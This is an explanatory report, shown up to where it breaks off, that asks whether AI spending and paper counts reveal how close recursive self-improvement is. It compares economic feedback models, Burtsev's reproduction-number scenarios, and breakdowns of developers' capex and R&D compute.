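# Do AI investment and research volume show how close recursive self-improvement is?

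## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does being close to it mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. It is already partly under way, with AI systems writing and debugging code, proposing experiments and analysing results at the companies and laboratories that build AI models ("developers" in this report). Spending on AI and the number of papers about it have grown over the same years. Whether either trend is a sign that RSI will soon sustain itself depends on how RSI is defined and what "close" means.

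### Origins of the idea

The argument for recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

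Later writers questioned whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from Good's premises, which imply that each machine can design a better one but not how much better. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, and it holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increase instead shrinks at every step, the machines keep improving, but their intelligence may converge on a ceiling.

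Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008, and think he may have coined it. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should, when applied to itself, either stall or improve at a runaway pace, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace.

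In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a savings example to explain what he means by recursion. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Someone else holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. Their holding grows by 4 per cent every year, because the reinvested interest also earns interest. A compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that optimises its own code once is like the first person's bond, because it runs faster afterwards but never improves again.

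The economist Robin Hanson, debating him in the comments, objected that "recursive" had two meanings. It could mean growth that accelerates, or a loop of factors in which each promotes the next, and some of these loops never produce acceleration. The objection still applies to much current use of the term.

What "self" covers has also shifted somewhat. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, treated RSI as a property of software. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies it to the whole development system, including human researchers, computing infrastructure, and procedures for testing and deploying models. Under this wider definition, RSI can occur while humans are still involved, which matters a good deal for what counts as "close".

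### Four meanings of one term

Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* surveyed how people use the term RSI in a note for METR, which measures the capabilities of frontier AI systems. Some people, including Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, require full autonomy. The economists dropped RSI as a technical term and defined four separate conditions, paraphrased in the table below.

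| Condition | What has to hold | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The output of AI systems today returns as an input to AI development tomorrow | Whether the effect is large or negligible |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether developers replace their researchers, and whether progress speeds up |
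| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion, in the strict sense | Capability goes to infinity in finite time | Where physical limits intervene |

Feedback alone is a very weak condition, since most technologies satisfy it. The main confusion is between automation and acceleration, which Good and many after him assumed automation would guarantee.

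Progress can slow down even when AI systems do all the research. Suppose that they do so at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and need twelve months to double the efficiency of its training methods. They have now used up the easy ideas, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes the systems 1.5 times as fast at research, the second doubling takes 16 months, the third about 21 and the fourth about 28. If each doubling instead makes them four times as fast, those doublings take six months, three months and six weeks. Research is fully automated in both cases, which differ only in how much each doubling speeds it up.

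Yudkowsky called the disappointing version an "intelligence fizzle". In it, engineers build millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but together the machines accomplish only slightly more than one would, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Bottlenecks can have the same effect as these diminishing returns, because even a cleverer experimenter has to wait if there aren't enough chips to run the experiments.

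In the laboratory with the shrinking intervals, twelve months plus six plus three and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by then. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Nobody expects a literal infinity, and acceleration may stop long before it reaches physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for acceleration that runs out, as when AI doubles the speed of software routines that already run at half their maximum possible efficiency and then cannot improve them further. Of the four conditions, self-sustaining acceleration is the one worth looking for, because feedback alone began long ago, full automation may change little, and a strict explosion is an idealisation. By their rough calculation, AI development has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

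The clause about outside inputs is an important part of that definition because developers buy more chips and hire more people every year. That alone could make capabilities improve faster, but progress would slow again when the buying and hiring slowed.

### The quantities involved

Economists describe the strength of a feedback loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with other things held fixed. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to staff is 0.4, one per cent more staff leads to 0.4 per cent more discoveries, and doubling the staff leads to roughly 32 per cent more. In a loop with several steps, each step has its own elasticity, and the loop's overall strength is the product of these elasticities, so a low elasticity at one step reduces the strength of the whole loop.

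Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, at a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a little over 2.5-fold per year.

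Capability itself is harder to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people.

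Cunningham and colleagues use both measures with reservations. An ECI point has no natural size, so any percentage increase in capability depends on how one converts points into a quantity. Models may also improve faster at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and parts of mathematics, than at messier work. A larger problem for this question is that both measures show how good models are but not why they improved. Burtsev makes the same complaint about the most relevant tests of research skill. They measure parts of the loop but do not yet show how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development.

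### What "close" can mean

People who call recursive self-improvement close may mean that little human work remains to be automated, that the feedback is nearly strong enough to sustain acceleration, or that it is only a few years away. These three kinds of closeness are easy to confuse, and each can change without the others.

One fairly concrete way to judge closeness is to list the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. However, the number of people involved is a poor guide to how much of the potential gain from AI's work reaches the next model. Burtsev notes that a highly autonomous workflow contributes little if its results fail evaluation, cannot run safely or are never used in the next model. A laboratory with many people can still pass on most of the potential gain if it checks and integrates the work of its AI systems efficiently.

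Feedback strength is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of the research behind the next improvement, relative to how much harder that research becomes. The threshold is the point where these two effects balance, and it can be written as a formula. A developer could be just below the threshold while humans still do half of its research.

The number of years remaining depends on how fast research advances as well as how far it has to go, and money affects the speed. In Burtsev's simulations, which use illustrative numbers and are not forecasts, research with no feedback takes 24 years to reach a level of capability he labels artificial general intelligence. If feedback rises modestly above the threshold for part of the way, research takes 12.9 years. The model implies that research with no feedback would also take 12.9 years if its baseline productivity, which more compute,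 money or staff can raise, were 86 per cent higher. The arrival time alone therefore cannot show whether feedback crossed the threshold or was absent altogether.

A change of budget can thus change two of the distances and leave the third the same. Suppose a developer doubles its spending and hands all its programming to AI agents, but its experiments still queue for chips. Less human work remains, and the extra money brings the next model forward. The feedback is hardly stronger, however, because a better programming agent's experiments would wait in the same queue. The third distance can also change while the other two stay the same. A developer that reviews AI-written code more quickly, so that more of it reaches the next model, strengthens its feedback without automating any further task. If its computing budget shrinks at the same time, the expected date may not move either.

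Dates still matter. In Burtsev's scenarios, the share of gains that survives review, testing and deployment rises with capability, so anything that speeds up capability growth also brings the crossing forward. Investment is relevant to timing under this assumption about feedback, but investment figures can't show whether the assumption holds.

### Indicators and the two-worlds test

Some of the available indicators measure inputs to AI development (money, compute and staff), and others measure the volume of its output (papers, patents and lines of code). A third group concerns feedback, meaning which results contribute to later research, how strongly, and through whom, since one developer's improvement may raise another's productivity.

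A demanding test for each indicator is whether it would differ between two worlds where AI progresses equally fast, one near the threshold and one far from it. The test holds the pace equal because we can already observe it, and an indicator that only tracks the pace adds no information about how close the threshold is.

Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2008. One of his readers had concluded that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018. As an outsider to the industry, he guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. If he was right, better computers sped up chip progress only slightly, and the steady pace of Moore's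 law must have had other causes. Hanson replied that the question needed a dividing line between a "tremendous" and a "fractional" effect. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration provides one.

The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, shows how a plain reading can fail the test. Yudkowsky uses it as a simple introductory case and says he is not arguing by analogy. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Each time the operators pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last step, k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, announced beforehand that this would happen. He had calculated k from the physics of the pile and did not need to extrapolate the curve.

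A pile with k = 0.5 that receives 50 neutrons per generation from an outside source settles at a level of 100. A pile with k = 0.99 that receives one per generation settles at the same level, so a counter would give the same reading for both, although the second is much closer to a runaway reaction. In AI research, money and staff correspond to the outside source. For a given pace of progress, more outside input implies weaker feedback, so high spending would, if anything, suggest that AI is further from the threshold. This inference fails if AI progress itself attracts the money, because investment is then part of the feedback loop.

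Counts of papers and code can rise in both worlds, and they give a result that the next model depends on the same weight as one that nobody ever uses. Evidence on feedback structure should pass the test almost by definition, but it is much scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure how much an extra unit of AI capability adds to research productivity. Existing studies of AI assistance do not report their results in a form that yields this number.

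## What decides whether AI progress sustains itself?

AI progress sustains itself when better AI helps research more than the growing difficulty of that research hinders it. Cunningham and colleagues express this balance as a sum of elasticities, and Burtsev expresses it as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to describe how a disease spreads. In the simplest case, a single developer has a fixed number of staff and chips, reinvests no revenue and learns nothing from its rivals.

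### Research without AI's help

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The yearly improvement in a technology depends on how many people work on it and on how advanced it already is:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and L is research labour. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much improvement in a year. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

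The exponent on A, 1 − β, is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, called the self-feedback elasticity. If it is 0.5, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency gains 1.41 times as much per year as before. Because its efficiency is now twice as large, its percentage growth rate has fallen by 29 per cent, and each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. Growth speeds up on its own only if the elasticity is above 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

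Cunningham and colleagues cite elasticity estimates well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also estimate an elasticity below 1 from self-feedback alone. With an elasticity below 1, growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising.

### The loop through capability

In the Jones model, better algorithms do no research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, as an input to further algorithmic improvement alongside human labour. A gain in efficiency then affects later gains both directly, as in the Jones model, and by making AI systems more capable of research. They call this second route the core feedback loop.

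The strength of the core loop is the product of its two elasticities. Suppose that one per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and that one per cent more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent. The loop's strength is then 0.6. Progress accelerates by itself if

self-feedback elasticity + core-loop elasticity > 1

The total is 1.1 with a self-feedback elasticity of 0.5, although neither part would be enough alone. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If one per cent more capability raised the yearly improvement by only 0.2 per cent, the total would be 0.9 and each doubling would take about 7 per cent longer than the one before.

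In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. To get closer to something measurable, the paper combines researchers, experimental compute and AI labour into one quantity, research effort, and rearranges the condition. Subtracting the self-feedback elasticity from both sides and dividing gives

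core-loop elasticity ÷ (1 − self-feedback elasticity) > 1

The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 in the first example and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 in the second. It is the product of the return to research, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

Researchers can estimate the return to research from historical data. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, rising research effort must be just offsetting the rising difficulty of research. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort then gives the return, which is how much progress a given increase in effort produces. If effort grows by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 10, the return is about 0.5. People would most like to use this method once AI feedback has begun to change the growth rate, but it works less well then.

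### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev's model includes the time it takes for an improvement to come back as better research. Its main equation is

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here x is capability and dx/dt is how fast it rises. Burtsev defines x by taking a fixed set of tasks, finding how far the lowest cost of doing each one to a given standard has fallen at constant prices, and averaging the logarithms of those reductions. The other terms are as follows.

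| Term | Name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| r | Baseline research productivity | Sets the speed of research at a given difficulty without AI feedback |
| f(x) | Ease of direct improvement | Falls as capability rises |
| σ | Frontier hardening | Gives the proportional rate at which f falls per unit of capability |
| Φ | Feedback potential | Raises research productivity as AI gets better |
| a | Recursive gain | Gives the rate at which Φ would rise with capability if every useful result reached the next system |
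| χ | Operational closure | Gives the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives development |
| τ | Feedback delay | Makes Φ depend on capability as it was τ years ago |

The threshold is easiest to see without the delay. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(speed) = ln r + ln f(x) + Φ

When capability rises by a small amount, ln f falls in proportion to σ and Φ rises in proportion to χa. Research therefore speeds up as capability rises if χa is larger than σ. Burtsev calls the ratio χa/σ the reproduction number, and progress amplifies itself when it is above 1. With a recursive gain (a) of 3, a closure (χ) of 0.8 and a hardening (σ) of 2, the reproduction number is 1.2. If only half of the potential gain survived development, closure would be 0.5 and the reproduction number would be 0.75.

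To include the delay, Burtsev considers a developer that gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. The lead has an immediate cost, because the developer now faces harder problems. Its benefit arrives later, when the improvement has gone through testing and training and become part of a new system. The lead therefore changes at the rate

−vσ × (lead now) + vχa × (lead τ years ago)

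where v is research throughput, the speed at which capability is already rising. The threshold is still at χa = σ, whatever the delay. A lead that exactly holds its size was just as large half a year ago, so it makes no difference which of the two values enters the sum. Above the threshold the lead grows, and below it the lead fades.

### When the two conditions are the same

Burtsev says his condition is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived. The two conditions are identical if there is no delay and x is the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, as a short calculation shows.

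If x is ln A, then the speed dx/dt is (dA/dt)/A, the proportional growth rate of efficiency. One per cent more efficiency changes the yearly gain, dA/dt, by the sum of the two elasticities. It also raises A itself by one per cent. The growth rate therefore changes by

self-feedback elasticity + core-loop elasticity − 1

In Burtsev's equation, the same small increase changes the growth rate by χa − σ, where χa is the realised gain and σ is hardening. The realised gain is the part that AI assistance contributes, so it equals the core-loop elasticity. Hardening equals one minus the self-feedback elasticity. The laboratory with a self-feedback elasticity of 0.5 and a core-loop elasticity of 0.6 therefore has a hardening of 0.5 and a realised gain of 0.6. Its reproduction number is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, the same as the ratio above.

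The threshold depends on x being the logarithm of efficiency. If x were efficiency itself, its speed would be the absolute yearly gain, which would rise whenever the elasticities summed to more than zero. A laboratory with a self-feedback elasticity of 0.5 and no AI assistance would then count as self-amplifying. Multiplying a capability scale by a constant doesn't move the threshold, because gain and hardening change by the same factor, but rescaling it nonlinearly can.

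*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Burtsev's definition avoids this ambiguity by using costs, which have a natural zero and unit. Benchmark scores such as the ECI have neither, so a faster rise in one is weak evidence about the threshold.

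### Why money changes the speed but not the threshold

More researchers or chips raise baseline productivity, r, and therefore throughput, v. In the equation for a developer's lead, v multiplies both terms. A developer with ten times the throughput exhausts the easier ideas ten times as fast but also turns better tools into results ten times as fast, so whichever effect was larger remains larger. In the logarithmic version, ln r is a separate term that doesn't depend on capability, so it drops out of the calculation of how speed changes as capability rises.

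A budget that keeps growing can still make progress accelerate. With no delay, Burtsev's equation implies that

growth in speed = growth in r + v × (χa − σ)

Two hypothetical developers both start with a hardening of 2 and a throughput of 1/24 per year, the values at the start of Burtsev's scenarios. The first has a reproduction number of 0.8 and a growing budget that raises r by 5 per cent a year, so its research speeds up by about 3.3 per cent a year. The second has a reproduction number of 1.2 and a flat budget, and its research speeds up by only about 1.7 per cent a year. The developer below the threshold therefore accelerates twice as fast. The difference between them would become visible only if the first developer's budget stopped growing, because its research would then begin to slow down.

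Burtsev concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that AI progress has passed the threshold. He would instead estimate recursive gain and hardening over successive development cycles.

### How long amplification takes to show

Throughput does affect how quickly a developer above the threshold pulls away from its former path. Near the threshold, Burtsev approximates the growth rate of a small lead as

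vσ(R − 1) ÷ (1 + vσRτ)

where R is the reproduction number. As throughput becomes very large, the growth rate approaches ln R ÷ τ. The times in the next table are calculated from these two expressions and do not appear in his paper. They assume a delay of half a year and a starting value of 0.083 per year for throughput times hardening.

| Throughput | Years for a lead to double if R = 1.2 | Years for a lead to halve if R = 0.8 |
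|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 44 | 43 |
| Ten times higher | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 1.6 |

In the first case, 0.083 × 0.2 is about 0.0167, and 1 + 0.083 × 1.2 × 0.5 is about 1.05. The lead therefore grows by about 0.0167 / 1.05, or 1.6 per cent, a year and doubles in about 44 years. This is not a forecast, because hardening and closure would change long before then. It does show that the effect just above the threshold can be too small to detect in noisy capability data.

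At a reproduction number of 0.8, higher throughput only makes a lead fade sooner. The lead is measured against the developer's own expected path, so it can fade even as capability rises faster than before. A well-funded developer below the threshold can therefore make very rapid progress while the effect of each improvement on later progress fades.

The last row of the table assumes unlimited throughput, so the doubling time there depends on the delay. A developer completes one round of feedback every half year, and each round multiplies the lead by 1.2, so doubling takes 3.8 rounds, or 1.9 years. Halving the delay would halve that time, but at the starting throughput it would only cut the doubling time from 44 years to about 43. Strengthening the loop at that throughput would have a much larger effect. Raising the reproduction number from 1.2 to 2.4 would reduce the doubling time to about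 6.5 years by Burtsev's full equation, almost as much as a tenfold increase in throughput would.

Raising throughput tenfold also takes a hundred times as much research labour in the Jones model with λ at 0.5. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this estimate may be optimistic, because standard growth models allow any speed of progress if enough researchers work at once. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory, which no number of today's engineers could make twice as productive within ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. AI training runs and experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work.

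Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing research into parallel tasks and recombining the results. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research, so the acceleration may end sooner than a reproduction number above 1 would imply.

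The delay also limits how explosive progress can become. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense needs rounds of improvement whose length shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, a laboratory that doubles its efficiency each round can double it at most once a month, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time" and says it probably has a lower limit. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, improving how developers train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement cover only a small part of AI development and would probably run out quickly. The essay suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, because falling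 generation times would be a more specific warning than rising capability scores.

### Why an episode of amplification can end

Burtsev simulates four developers that differ only in recursive gain. Capability starts at 0, and the limit of the current research paradigm is 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), where x is capability, so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 at AGI and 10 at ASI. Closure starts at one half and approaches 1 as capability rises. He set the baseline speed so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, in line with recent expert surveys.

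| Scenario | Recursive gain | Reproduction number at start | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

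The crossing times are Burtsev's, and the reproduction numbers follow from his formula.

In the smooth-scaling scenario, the developer never comes near the threshold and progress never accelerates, but feedback still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and ASI by about 22. By the time the developer reaches AGI, AI assistance has made research roughly a quarter more productive, while the ease of direct improvement has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. Progress has therefore slowed to a little under a third of its original speed, whereas without feedback it would have slowed to a quarter.

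The weak scenario best shows why the threshold may not be visible in a trend. By Burtsev's formula, the reproduction number rises above 1 at a capability of about 0.11 and falls below it again at about 0.30, well short of AGI. If we ignore the half-year delay, the speed of progress stays within about a tenth of its starting value all the way to AGI. It rises by only about 2 per cent while the reproduction number is above 1. An observer would see steady progress before, during and after the crossing, even though feedback brings AGI forward by 11 years.

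The episode ends because closure can't rise above 1, while hardening has no such limit. From 0.11 to 0.30, closure rises from about 0.75 to 0.95, which leaves little room for further increase. Hardening continues to increase and, as capability approaches the limit of the paradigm, exceeds any fixed recursive gain. The developer keeps the capability it has gained but can no longer turn a small lead into a larger one.

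The episode lasts longer when feedback is stronger. In the transient-takeoff scenario, it ends at a capability of about 0.67, between AGI and ASI. In the rapid scenario, it ends at about 0.87, so the developer passes both levels within the same episode. The scenarios differ much more after AGI than before it, because feedback has had longer to compound. AGI arrives 3.9 years earlier in the rapid scenario than in the transient one, and the interval between AGI and ASI shrinks from 2.7 years to about five months.

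A major discovery could restart amplification. In the weak scenario, the reproduction number has fallen to about 0.75 by the time of AGI. If a new architecture moved the limit from 1 to 2, hardening at that point would fall from 4 to 1.33, and the reproduction number would rise to about 2.2. Progress could then come in separate bursts, each within a different research paradigm.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a limit on capability. Suppose that training a model needs two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, training would only become twice as efficient. The loop might look strong while the improvable process still used much of the compute, then weaken as the other process came to use most of it. Shortages of human judgement or data would weaken the loop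 in the same way.

A reproduction number above 1 therefore describes the current state of research and implies little about how long the acceleration will last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a strict intelligence explosion, because stronger feedback later can make up for weak feedback at one stage. It still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for such an explosion.

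### Where the separation breaks down

Burtsev's paper is a single-author preprint, and he says that direct empirical estimates do not yet constrain recursive gain, the shape of the hardening curve or the rise in closure. The threshold is better supported than the years in his scenarios, because nine economists derived nearly the same condition from a different model. But agreement between the two models is not evidence that either describes a real laboratory, and both treat capability as a single number.

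That simplification may hide a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip delivers on those tasks. Combining them into a single number assumes that one can replace the other, as if enough first-year students could do the work of the best researcher in the field. In Tadepalli's model, both must improve quickly, and the slower one determines whether acceleration lasts.

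Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. Under Tadepalli's formula, with the degree of substitution between tasks that he uses, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone, because the remaining tasks would limit the total. If AI can instead do nearly every task, but the chips supply only as much labour as the existing staff, output can at most double. A developer could therefore have a high average score and still be held back by either the share of tasks AI can do or the amount of labour its chips supply.

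The cancellation of throughput is also a feature of the minimal model, in which money affects only r. Burtsev first considers chips as a limit on what a developer can deploy. He reruns the weak scenario, assuming that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that capacity grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the developer has eight times the compute it needs when it reaches AGI, the limit never matters. With twice the compute it needs, ASI arrives later, and with three-quarters of it, both AGI and ASI arrive later. The reproduction number at a given capability is the same in all three cases.

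He then concedes that compute can also change the feedback itself, by strengthening recursive gain, raising closure or shortening the delay. Suppose a developer has a recursive gain of 3.2 and a hardening of 2, and its AI systems propose more experiments than its chips can run. If half of the potential gain survives, closure is 0.5 and the reproduction number is 0.8. If the developer then buys enough chips to run all the proposed experiments and closure rises to 0.75, the reproduction number rises to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. The number would have stayed at 0.8 if the developer had used the new chips only to do more of the research it was already doing.

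How often the first case occurs depends on whether AI labour can replace experiments or needs more of them to be useful. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using two versions of the relationship between compute and research labour. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. It is therefore still unclear whether a large purchase of chips changes only the pace of research or also changes the feedback.

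## What do investment figures reveal?

Reported totals for "AI investment" rarely show whether new chips go to research that had been delayed by a shortage of them. The phrase covers spending on data centres, the money developers raise, their research budgets, the share of those budgets spent on computing, and the cost of training a single model. These amounts range from about half a billion dollars to more than $700 billion a year, and the same dollar can be counted in several of them.

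### From data centres to training runs

The largest figure is capital expenditure (capex), which the big technology companies now spend mainly on chips and data centres. Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

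Much of this money doesn't buy anything AI researchers can use this year. Some of it pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and it then runs for years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent capacity to other companies, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements.

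According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was an estimated 10 to 15 per cent. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

Developers then divide their compute between research and development (R&D) and inference, which here means running finished models for customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, giving R&D a 60 per cent share. If all five developers matched that share, their R&D would use less than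 30 per cent of the world's AI compute. Other organisations do AI research too, but probably with fewer chips each.

Funding rounds are a poor guide to current research because developers may not spend the money for years. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That is about seven times the $8.95 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with the $141 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration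 Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The sale would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before costs.

Adding funding to capex also counts some money twice. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic uses Amazon's investment to rent Amazon's chips, and Amazon uses the rent to buy more chips, the same dollar appears in a funding round, a compute bill and a capex total.

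A developer's research budget is more relevant, but few developers publish one. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which 42 per cent was for R&D compute. Another $2.9 billion went to staff and other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate. More recent figures are less detailed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total combines research with serving customers.

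The smallest figure is the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending went to final runs. Leaked investor documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed "several" meant two and doubled the research figure, which brought the total for R&D compute to $5 billion.

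It then estimated what each released model had cost to train. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With values near the middle of those ranges, such as 70,000 chips, 125 days and $2 an hour, the run would cost $420 million. All the final training runs came to about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

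*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
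| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The pattern holds across companies of very different sizes, although the percentages are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

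Final training runs can shrink while research grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Judging OpenAI's research by the size of its largest training run would have wrongly suggested a decline.

### Spending and the return to research

Even a complete research budget would enter the threshold condition at only one point, the return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Nobody can observe research effort directly, but Cunningham and colleagues derive its growth from spending by correcting for prices:

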